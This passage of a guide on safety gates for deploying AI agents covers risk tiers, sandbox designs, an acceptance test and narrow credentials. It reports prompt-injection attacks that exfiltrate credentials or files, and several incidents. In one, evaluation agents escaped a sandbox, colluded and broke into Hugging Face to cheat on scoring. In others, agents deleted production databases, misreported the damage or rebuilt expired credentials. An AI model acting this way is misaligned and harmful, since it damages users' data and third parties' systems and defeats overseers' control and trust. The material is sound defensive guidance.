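- Low risk covers systems that only search, retrieve or summarise, for example. The owner completes a checklist.
- Moderate risk covers systems that analyse internal business data and use tools in a limited way. Stanford adds accuracy testing, regular monitoring and a route for passing problems to a person.
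- High risk covers systems that act on sensitive data, work across official records without human oversight or do things that are hard to reverse. Stanford adds human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch.

The other classification depends on where the agent acts and who receives its output. An agent may assist one individual, run an internal workflow or deal with people outside the organization. Internal workflow agents need credentials with narrow permissions, sandboxing, human review and comprehensive audit logging.

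Stanford would classify the housing-benefit agent as a high-risk internal workflow agent, so it would face every candidate gate except a spend limit, or five of the six. Stanford advises rate limits and human approval for spending, but neither is a cap on spending.

The tiers can overlap because a system belongs to a tier, even the low one, if it meets any one of that tier's criteria. For example, a read-only agent that reads medical records fits both the low and high tiers. The sensible reading is that the higher tier applies, and deployers who copy the tiers should state this in their own version.

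*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the voluntary framework as guidance. IMDA asks organisations to assess each use case first, including how reversible the agent's actions are. It accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. In LatticeFlow's breakdown, these checkpoints include changes to sensitive data, final decisions in high-risk domains, deletions, messages to outsiders and payments.

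AIUC doesn't always require human approval. Its submission gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. As evidence, AIUC expects a configuration that authorises and validates tools, limits on rates or transactions, and records of each tool call. It lists human approval only as a "supplemental control" that a firm may select. More generally, AIUC wants controls on serious actions to suit the risk, and it counts approval as one option alongside value limits, a second approver and automated monitoring.

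Making human approval optional is reasonable for the $300 payments. Software can cap the loss from a refund, and the cap stays reliable through a long day, when a human reviewer may tire. This is the best argument for making approval optional, but it doesn't apply to refusals of housing benefit, because they have no amount to cap.

AIUC, a venture-backed startup, has a commercial interest in certification, though it leaves the decision to deploy with the institution. Its standard dates only from 2025. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that how much a certificate will matter depends on the standard's structure, governance and market acceptance.

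| Source | Which agents it covers | Where a person should approve |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | High-impact actions, and checkpoints where an error would be costly |
| IMDA | Any agent, after an assessment of the use case | High-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Stanford | All AI systems at the university, in three tiers | Spending, deletions, outside messages, publishing, deployments, and changes to permissions or official records |
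| AIUC | Agents at financial institutions, in this submission | Where the firm selects approval as a control |

All four call for controls on serious actions, and three call for a person to approve at least some of those actions. This goes further than the six candidate gates, which require a person only for decisions about individuals. A deployer can close this gap by limiting the agent to an account that can prepare an irreversible action but not complete it.

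The sources agree less about the emergency stop. Stanford requires a tested one for high-risk systems, and AIUC wants staff to be able to pause an agent or revoke its access, and wants this ability tested. The six agencies recommend ways to interrupt an agent during a task, but their appendix of prerequisites doesn't include one. The sources also differ on sandboxing. The agencies' appendix makes it a general prerequisite, while Stanford applies it to internal workflow agents. Neither makes it depend on whether the agent runs code.

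The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, also has a top ten for agentic applications. Because it lists risks, a deployer can't use it directly as a set of gates, but it is useful for finding omissions. When Naik and colleagues compared it with their own scheme, they found that their scheme didn't cover managing agents' identities over time or securing the channels between agents. None of the six candidate gates covers those channels either. The city can ignore that gap because its housing-benefit agent works alone, but a company that runs a team of agents would have to address it.

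### How AgentStripes selects its gates

In AgentStripes, Naik and colleagues rate one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities in 12 areas, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The agent earns up to seven "stripes" based on its weighted score, but the gates can hold it below that level.

Nine of the 40 capabilities are gates. Three of them, together with the protection of secrets, make up a "basics" gate, which tests whether outsiders can assess the agent at all. It needs a documented purpose, instructions that let someone else run it, and clear descriptions of its tools. An agent that lacks any of the basics stays at zero stripes. The safety gate has six capabilities, and an agent that isn't at least adequate on each one that applies to it can't rise above one stripe:

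- **Untrusted input separated:** the agent passes outside content to the model as data, apart from the instructions.
- **Consequential actions controlled:** actions with real effects wait for approval, or other constraints stop a mistake from doing serious harm.
- **Runs bounded:** a run can't continue without a limit on steps, time or spending.
- **Failures surfaced:** the agent reports or handles errors and never hides them.
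- **Secrets protected:** no passwords or keys are in the published code.
- **Execution isolated:** generated code runs in a sandbox. This applies only if the agent runs code.

Above two stripes, the developer has to demonstrate the safety behaviours in actual runs, because written evidence isn't enough. For isolation, that means testing the sandbox with at least ten generated programs that try to read secrets, write outside their workspace or open a network connection. Each scenario runs at least five times, and the sandbox has to contain every attempt.

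Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 public code repositories, using only code and documentation, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Three AI judges, all Claude models, rated each repository. Seventeen reached level one, one reached level two, and the other 12 remained undecided. The most common shortfalls in the safety ratings were in isolating code (16 repositories) and controlling consequential actions (15).

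The 12 undecided cases reflect limits of the review more than properties of the agents. Each judge saw a selection of files totaling at most 90,000 characters, and in every undecided case the selection left out relevant material, such as the file that sets the step limit. When a new panel judged the same selections, it gave 27 of the 30 repositories the same level. In a separate comparison of 22 repositories, both the panel and most of the selections changed, and only 11 levels stayed the same, which is no better than chance.

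A deployer's human reviewers face the same problem if the team that wants to launch the agent chooses which documents they see. The deployer can prevent this by specifying the evidence for each gate in advance. For the housing-benefit agent, that evidence would include the sandbox settings and the permissions on its payment account.

The choice of gates also affected the results far more than the scoring did. Naik and colleagues varied the weights, the credit for evidence and other scoring settings together 2,000 times, and no variation changed the final level of more than one repository. Lowering the safety gate's pass mark from adequate to basic changed the level of 13. The researchers set the pass mark by their own judgement and haven't tested it against actual harm.

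Triggers also made a large difference. The researchers rescored the repositories as if the agents could only read, which removed the requirements on consequential actions and isolation, and ten repositories rose from one stripe to two. A deployer who applied every gate to every agent would have held those ten back for lacking controls that a read-only agent doesn't need.

Seven of the repositories were frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and six of these failed the safety gate. Three of the six failed only because a safeguard they include is off by default: approval of actions in LangGraph, a step limit in Agno and sandboxed execution in OpenAI's toolkit for Python. A deployer can correct this in the settings, but only if someone checks them, because product descriptions will list the safeguard whether or not it is on.

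AgentStripes also makes isolation a gate, but it only partly matches the candidate gate on spending, because a step or time limit can satisfy its rule on bounded runs too. Traceability, the emergency stop and least privilege aren't gates in the scheme. It rates traceability and the emergency stop as medium severity. It rates least privilege as high severity but classes it as an "emerging" practice, which can raise an agent's score but never lower it, so an agent with far too much access loses no points. The planned revision will score least privilege normally.

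These omissions make some sense because AgentStripes grades a release before any organisation has connected it to its own systems. At that stage, the release has no access to the city's payment account. Once the city grants that access, how much it could lose depends largely on the account's permissions and how quickly staff can cut the agent off.

Naik and colleagues say that nobody should use their levels to accept an agent for deployment, because no evidence yet supports that use. The safety gate is based on a typical agent that acts for users on inputs it doesn't control, and a real deployment needs an analysis of its own hazards. A deployer can check its own list against theirs, but theirs doesn't cover everything. For example, none of the six candidate gates requires an agent to report its failures. The housing-benefit agent could tell an official that it had paid a tenant's arrears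 when the payment had timed out, and still pass all six. The city has good reason to test for that before launch, even if it doesn't make the test a gate.

### When the agent changes

The inventory describes one version of the agent with one set of permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. Its owner reviews those permissions only at initial deployment, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

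AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model or provider, revised prompts, new tools or data sources, wider permissions, higher transaction limits, added memory, and use on a larger scale or with different customers. An incident or a near miss should prompt one too. The reassessment can usually be narrow if the deployer can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

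Suppose the city lets the housing-benefit agent email applicants to ask for missing documents. The same six gates apply, but staff can't undo a sent email, and an email could reveal one household's finances to another. The limited-access gate therefore needs a fresh review before the first email goes out, while the sandbox and the spend limit need only a quick check that nothing has changed.

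## Isolating the code an agent runs

The housing-benefit agent runs programs that nobody has reviewed, which security engineers call arbitrary code execution. It is designed to do this so that it can handle payslips in unexpected formats.

Coding agents depend even more on running code, because they have to test whether what they write works. Other agents increasingly write throwaway scripts too, according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a guide from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, whose staff attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Agents also run code written by strangers, such as the downloaded scripts and third-party plugins that Wang and Zheng (2026) list in *Sandlock*. One task may start such programs dozens of times a minute, according to the paper, so no reviewer could keep up.

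An agent can also run code when its builder never meant it to. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks, and each flaw let an attacker run code remotely. A deployer who skips the sandbox because the agent only calls fixed tools is trusting the framework to have no such flaw, and should at least keep the framework up to date.

### What the code can reach

A program normally has all the permissions of the account that starts it. On an ordinary laptop, it can read and delete the user's documents. It can often read login keys and cloud credentials too, because many developer tools store them in well-known places in the home folder. It can connect to anything the laptop can, which in an office may include a payroll server that outsiders can't reach. It can also change files that the computer runs whenever the user opens a command line, so the damage can outlast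 the agent's session.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training against prompt injection helped little because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

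Limits on what an agent's code can do have to come from the operating system, since the harness can't predict what a program will do. NVIDIA reports that attackers often reach a blocked tool through an allowed one, and the operating system's limits apply to both tools.

The design of the isolation doesn't depend on why the code is harmful. The agent may have made a mistake, followed an injected instruction, or found a route to its goal that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic, for example, has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs and treats the agent itself as the adversary, whatever the cause.

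### Kinds of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs must send it requests, known as system calls, to open a file, use the network or start another program. A flaw in the kernel can let a program take over the whole machine, so the host's safety depends partly on whether the agent's code uses the host's kernel or a different one.

The start-up times in this table are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng.

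| Kind of isolation | What it separates | What stays shared | Start-up | When it suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | Chosen files, connections and system calls | The machine, its kernel and usually the user's account | 6–30 ms | A developer supervises the agent on their own computer |
| Container | The file system, running programs and network settings | The host's kernel | 300 ms | The host holds nothing valuable apart from the job itself |
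| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The same, plus most contact with the host's kernel | A small part of the host's kernel | 200 ms | Strangers can influence the code, and virtual machines aren't practical |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The whole operating system, including its kernel | The hardware and the software that manages the virtual machines | 100 ms | Jobs for different customers or households share a host |
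| Separate machine | The hardware as well | The network, and any accounts the code can use | Varies | The code may be built to attack, or the usual host is too valuable to risk |

**Process restrictions**, such as Seatbelt on a Mac or Landlock and seccomp on Linux, are built into the operating system. They need no copy of the user's files or tools, so they are quick to start and convenient to use. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain that the coding tool Cursor uses Seatbelt on Macs because virtual machines would start too slowly and take too much memory. The weakness of process restrictions is that the restricted code shares a kernel with the rest of the system. Wang and Zheng built a sandbox of this type and explicitly exclude kernel flaws from the threats it defends against.

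**Containers** give a program its own file system, where someone first has to install the right software. After that, they take little time or memory. In tests for *VLM-in-Sandbox* (2026), a system in which models analyse images with code, creating, starting and removing a container took 0.82 seconds, or 2% of an average run. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that a container used about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at peak, so running 512 at once took up only 5% of a large server's memory. But containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that code in one container can exploit threatens all the others, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026).

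**gVisor** puts a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20% to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. Neither matters much when the model takes between half a second and three seconds to respond. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, programs that mostly calculate slow down little or not at all, but databases and other programs that constantly read and write do slow down. Some Linux software may not run properly because gVisor reimplements Linux's interfaces. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but cautions that its guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

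**Small virtual machines** each have their own kernel. To reach the host, the code would have to break out through the software that manages the virtual machine. Firecracker, one example of this software, is deliberately small. *Tide* (2026) reports that platforms running agents for many customers now favour this kind of isolation. It needs hardware support, which can be a problem for a deployer whose server is already a rented virtual machine. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which nesting one virtual machine inside another increased start-up time by 114%.

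**A separate machine** keeps the code off valuable hardware, but someone has to rent and maintain it and copy files back and forth. How well it isolates the code depends on what it is connected to. A spare computer on the office network with an employee's passwords on it is about as dangerous as the employee's laptop. Hosted services usually combine the two strongest kinds of isolation by running each agent in a small virtual machine on the provider's servers.

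Stronger isolation can be faster to start. In Wang and Zheng's figures, a Firecracker virtual machine starts in a third of the time a Docker container takes. If the housing-benefit agent ran each of its 400 daily cases in a new virtual machine that took 0.3 seconds to start, startup would take two minutes of computing time a day, so speed is a poor reason for the city to choose weaker isolation.

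A better reason to vary the strength of isolation is that some users can judge an agent's commands and others can't. Anthropic uses process restrictions for Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers and can tell what a command would do. It chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it doesn't expect office workers to judge commands. The city's benefits agent is closer to Cowork, since nobody at the city will be reading its commands.

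Deployers should avoid writing their own sandbox. Across Anthropic's products, the company's own additions failed while the standard components did not. Widely used isolation software has withstood years of attacks, and a city's IT department can't test its own sandbox that thoroughly in a few months.

### Settings that make isolation count

A virtual machine offers little protection if it has open internet access and contains the office passwords. NVIDIA lists nine controls and treats three as mandatory because they block the most serious attacks that prompt injection makes possible. In its guidance, "workspace" means the folder the agent is working in.

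| Control | NVIDIA's status | Setting for the housing-benefit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse outgoing connections except to known, safe destinations | Mandatory | The script has no network access |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | One temporary folder per case |
| Block writing to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | The agent's configuration stays outside the virtual machine |
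| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Only one applicant's documents are present |
| Sandbox every tool and add-on as well as the command line | Recommended | Document converters run in the same virtual machine |
| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | A small virtual machine |
| Ask the user afresh for every exception | Recommended | The script gets no exceptions |
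| Supply only the secrets a task needs | Recommended | No secrets inside |
| Dispose of the sandbox or reset it regularly | Recommended | Destroyed after each case |

Blocking outgoing connections stops a program from sending data out or receiving commands from an attacker's server. It has to be combined with limits on file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits an agent could send out any key it can read, and that without file limits it could tamper with the system until it regained network access.

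The list of permitted destinations needs care too. Claude Cowork's list included the address of Anthropic's own service, which it has to reach. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox worked as designed, because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now blocks requests to its service unless they carry the session's own token, and it advises builders to treat each entry as permission to use everything the destination offers.

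Wang and Zheng make a similar point about addresses and recommend rules that specify the type of request and the page. For example, a coding agent may need to download packages from a public library but doesn't need to publish any. The housing-benefit agent can avoid the problem by running its scripts without network access, since they only do arithmetic on files already in the sandbox. The harness and the model do need a network, so they run outside the sandbox.

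**Configuration files** get their own rule because they may sit inside the workspace, where the agent is otherwise free to write. They can include commands that the agent's software runs automatically, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit these files can arrange for its own code to run later without restrictions. In a shared project, the altered file also reaches every colleague who copies the project. NVIDIA would therefore bar the agent from editing these files even with the user's approval, so the user has to make any changes by hand.

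Settings files that come with someone else's project are just as risky. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

**Secrets.** Passwords and keys are safest outside the sandbox, where an intermediary program can add them to approved requests so that the agent can use a service without ever having them. Anthropic does this when Claude Code runs on its servers, and Prasakis does the same for the key that gives the agent access to the model.

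**Disposal.** A long-lived sandbox fills up with old documents, downloaded programs and leftover passwords that are useful to an attacker who gets in later. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or resetting it regularly, for example once a week. A weekly reset would be too infrequent for the city, because by Friday one household's script could read the payslips of almost 2,000 others.

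NVIDIA wrote its list mainly for coding agents. A developer who lets an agent read too much mostly risks their own files or their employer's. The housing-benefit agent handles strangers' finances, so the city has good reason to add three of the recommended controls to its gate: the limit on what the agent can read, the exclusion of secrets, and disposal after each case.

### An acceptance test

The settings page may show that a sandbox is on when it isn't working. *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench*, part of NVIDIA's product documentation, warns that some agents' sandboxes need system features that may be missing inside a container, and may then silently fall back to weaker protection. Wang and Zheng's sandbox does not start if the features it needs are missing, which is much safer. A deployer can find out which of these its sandbox does by trying every forbidden action on the machine where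 the agent will run.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Connect to a website that isn't on the list, by name and by numeric address | Refused, and the website's log shows no visit |
| Look up the address of an unlisted website | Refused |
| Connect to an internal system, such as the payroll server | Refused |
| Use a permitted service with a key from another account | Refused |
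| Write a file to the home folder | Refused |
| Write through a shortcut in the workspace that points outside it | Refused |
| Change the agent's configuration | Refused, with no option to approve |
| Find a fake password planted on the host | Nothing found |
| Start a second program that repeats all these attempts | Every attempt refused |
| Leave a file behind, finish the job and start a new one | The file is gone |
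| Start the sandbox with a required system feature switched off | The agent's code doesn't run |

The tester should make the attempts through the agent's own code tool, with the settings it will have at launch. The deployer should control the website in the first row so that the tester can read its log. If any attempt in the table succeeds, the agent fails the gate.

A refusal shows that the sandbox works only if the attempt would have succeeded without it. A connection to a misspelt address, for example, fails on any computer. The tester can rule this out by first running the same attempts on a spare machine with no sandbox, where they should all succeed. The tester should also run an ordinary task in the sandbox from start to finish, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass every refusal test but be useless.

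These attempts are fixed scripts, so they are easy to repeat after each update. Naik and colleagues test sandboxes with generated programs, which are a useful addition because a model may try things that a tester wouldn't.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No acceptance test can show that a sandbox has no unknown flaws. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox it used for cybersecurity evaluations, but in July 2026 agents in one of those evaluations escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

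The evaluation measured how well models can attack software, so OpenAI ran it without many of the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

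The nonprofit evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had initially described the aim as getting the test's solutions.

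METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, although METR says it noted any important removals in the text.

OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the agents closely enough. It has software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but the software wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was.

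OpenAI has since started to build more isolated sandboxes and to test them continuously against simulated attacks. It has also redesigned its network controls so that a single compromised component shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. The network redesign is the most useful change for other deployers to copy. The city could block outbound connections both in the virtual machine's settings and at a separate firewall, so that one mistake or flaw wouldn't give the code internet access.

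The benefits agent is much less likely to attack its sandbox than OpenAI's agents were, because those agents included a highly capable research model and their task was to break into software. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its public product could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation. Impossible tasks also contributed heavily to the incident. Before it, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A deployer can remove some of the pressure to attack the sandbox by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as marking a payslip as unreadable and passing it to an official.

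TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents that came to light the same summer. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems; one case went undetected for months. Meta reported that a model had breached an outside company during a security test, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI left its test environment to look up answers. In several cases the cause was an unintended internet connection or a configuration error. The acceptance test is designed to catch such mistakes, though it would miss a previously unknown flaw.

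On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in. The complaint alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation.

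Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at an early stage, and the court may side with either party. But if every major lab knows about the problem, as Pusateri says, companies that deploy agents from now on will find it hard to claim that they couldn't have foreseen it.

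### The data inside the sandbox

A sandbox protects the machine around it much better than the data inside it. Prasakis distinguishes the sandbox's boundary with the host from its boundary with the outside world, and a product can be strong at only one of them. His own product, for example, runs the agent in a small virtual machine, but the agent can still read, change or delete anything in the folder that the user shares with it. Users can switch off the agent's internet access but can't yet choose which other sites to permit.

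For many agents, the best protection is to put less in the isolated environment. The city can give each script copies of one applicant's documents, so a script that deletes everything destroys only those copies. Where an agent has to work on the originals, finer permissions help. Claude Cowork, for instance, lets users share a folder as read-only or allow the agent to edit files but not delete them.

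Some jobs need a stranger's document, private data and a network connection, a combination that makes a leak possible. Wang and Zheng suggest dividing such a job into stages with different limits, so that one stage reads the document without network access and another uses the network without receiving the document. The city could do this by having the harness accept only a few numbers from the script, such as monthly income and rent, which would leave no field for passing on an instruction hidden in a payslip.

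The numbers may still be wrong even when the sandbox works. If a doctored payslip leads the agent to write a script that leaves out half of someone's income, the script can run safely and return a wrong figure in the correct format. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output, so the city has to rely on other controls, including the $300 limit on payments and the official who decides each case.

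### The cost to usefulness

Developers complain that sandboxes get in the way, and many don't use one. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, most of them engineers, and only 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox. Among the 33 who had ever used one, eight had trouble with network connections, eight with repeating their setup, and seven with sharing files. The survey was informal and drew on his own contacts, so the results may not hold for developers in general. Most of these complaints are about setup, which a company can do once for all its staff by providing a sandbox with the usual tools installed.

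Agents can also work worse in a sandbox. When Cursor first tested its sandbox, the agent kept retrying commands that the sandbox had blocked. The developers changed the error messages to name the restriction and, in some cases, to suggest asking the user for permission. The agent then recovered much better, and its scores on the company's internal benchmark improved significantly.

In return, a sandbox lets an agent do more without asking. Anthropic found in internal use that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures measure different things in different products, and both come from companies promoting their own sandboxes, but one would expect a reduction because there is little reason to ask about a command that can't reach anything important.

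The permission requests that a sandbox removes provided little protection, since Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the requests they saw. The remaining requests are mostly about actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

Some tools can't run in a sandbox. Anthropic originally ran Claude Cowork's local add-ons inside the virtual machine, but some needed to work with programs on the user's own computer, such as databases. Anthropic moved the add-ons out and let administrators decide which ones to allow. A deployer should record any such tool as running outside the sandbox, because the isolation gate no longer covers it and its safety depends on what its account is allowed to do.

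## Limiting access and approving irreversible actions

Most of an agent's tools work through accounts on other systems, where the sandbox has no effect. If one of those accounts can delete a database, so can the agent. Forbidding deletion in the prompt makes it less likely, but it is not a hard gate because nothing enforces it.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, even though he had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was only an instruction to the model. The most important missing control was a separate test database, because the agent was developing against the same database that the live application used. Replit, which also hosts the finished applications, began introducing separate test databases after the incident.

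The agent's own report of the damage was also unreliable. Lemkin later said the report was wrong about the deletion and that, in hindsight, he would have challenged it.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar deletion on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file.

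Someone had created that key to manage web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, including live ones. A single request deleted the database in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

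Crane blames both vendors, though his own company had left the key where the agent could find it. The most important missing control was a narrow credential. If the key had worked only for web addresses, the request would have failed whatever the agent decided. PocketOS had separate test and live systems, but the separation didn't protect the live system because a live key was accessible from the test system.

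When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why it acted, since a model generates an explanation the same way as any other text. But the list suggests that the agent had been given relevant rules and that they hadn't stopped it.

### Enforcement outside the model

Vendors sell filters that try to detect malicious instructions, but these have the same weakness as a rule in the prompt. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a test of 12 published defences by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When attackers could adapt to each defence, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them.

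Newer results look much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated check, instead of the user, reviews the coding agent's actions. An outside company ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three current Claude models in this mode, and none succeeded. However, the company had optimised the attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how the new models would fare against an attacker who adapts to them. It also doesn't apply to cases like Replit and PocketOS, where there was no attacker.

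Microsoft reached a similar view after a year of running its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (August 2026) describes four incidents, none of which involved an attacker. Microsoft's engineers now assume that the agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, and five controls outside the model limit what it can do.

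The first is a separate identity. An agent that borrows an employee's login can do everything the employee can, and staff can't cut it off without locking out the employee. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends unique identities for agents and describes credentials that show which agent is acting and on whose behalf.

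An agent that several people share needs its own account and permissions that depend on who is asking. Otherwise, a junior employee could use it to do something that only an administrator may do. Microsoft sets the agent's tools, data and credentials according to the person making the request. This would have stopped the insider in the six agencies' example, who got a patching agent to delete firewall logs.

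Credentials should also expire when the task ends, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Expiry alone wasn't enough in an early Microsoft test. When its GitHub access expired, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for reuse.

Microsoft now keeps real credentials outside the sandbox and gives the agent's programs a placeholder. An intermediary swaps the placeholder for a real credential, but only for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. If the agent occasionally needs more access, an administrator can grant it temporary permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, these can't exceed the administrator's own.

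Permission to read should be separate from permission to write. The SRE Agent's connections to Google Cloud, for instance, start with read access. Reading can still do harm if the agent can send out what it reads. Microsoft's agent once had to interpret a screenshot without a tool for viewing images, so it uploaded the screenshot, which was a test image, to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Another time it found a password in a customer's code, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them.

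Test systems need their own credentials, and live credentials should not be stored anywhere the agent can access. Willison advises that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

The last control is a policy check on every call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Code outside the model has to compare each request with a written policy that covers the tool, the record, the amount and the person asking. It should refuse any request the policy doesn't list, and all requests if the check stops working.

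*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tests a check of this kind by sending 280 harmful requests straight to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The checker blocked 98.9% of them, so about three got through, and it blocked no legitimate requests. Fokou designed both the system and the tests, and another deployer's block rate could be quite different.

Policy checks also miss routes that nobody thought of. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel that bypassed the check. The account's own permissions matter because if the account can't delete a record, every route to deletion fails.

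| Control | Setting for the housing-benefit agent | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Its own accounts for the mailbox, case system and payments | Disable the accounts: the agent stops and no employee loses access |
| Short-lived credentials | Access to one household's file, ending with the case | Try yesterday's credential: every system refuses it |
| Reading apart from writing | It can read the file and add a recommendation, but not edit bank details | Try to change an account number with the agent's credential |
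| Test apart from live | Invented households, and no live keys in the test system | Search the test system for live keys, and try its credentials on live payments |
| Policy check on every call | Only listed tools, the current case and payments of up to $300 | Request an unlisted tool, then switch off the check: both times, nothing runs |

### Combinations that need a person

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may then fetch the private data and send it out. Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely.

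Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context.

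The main difference is in the third property. The trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting files or moving money.

| What the agent combines | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
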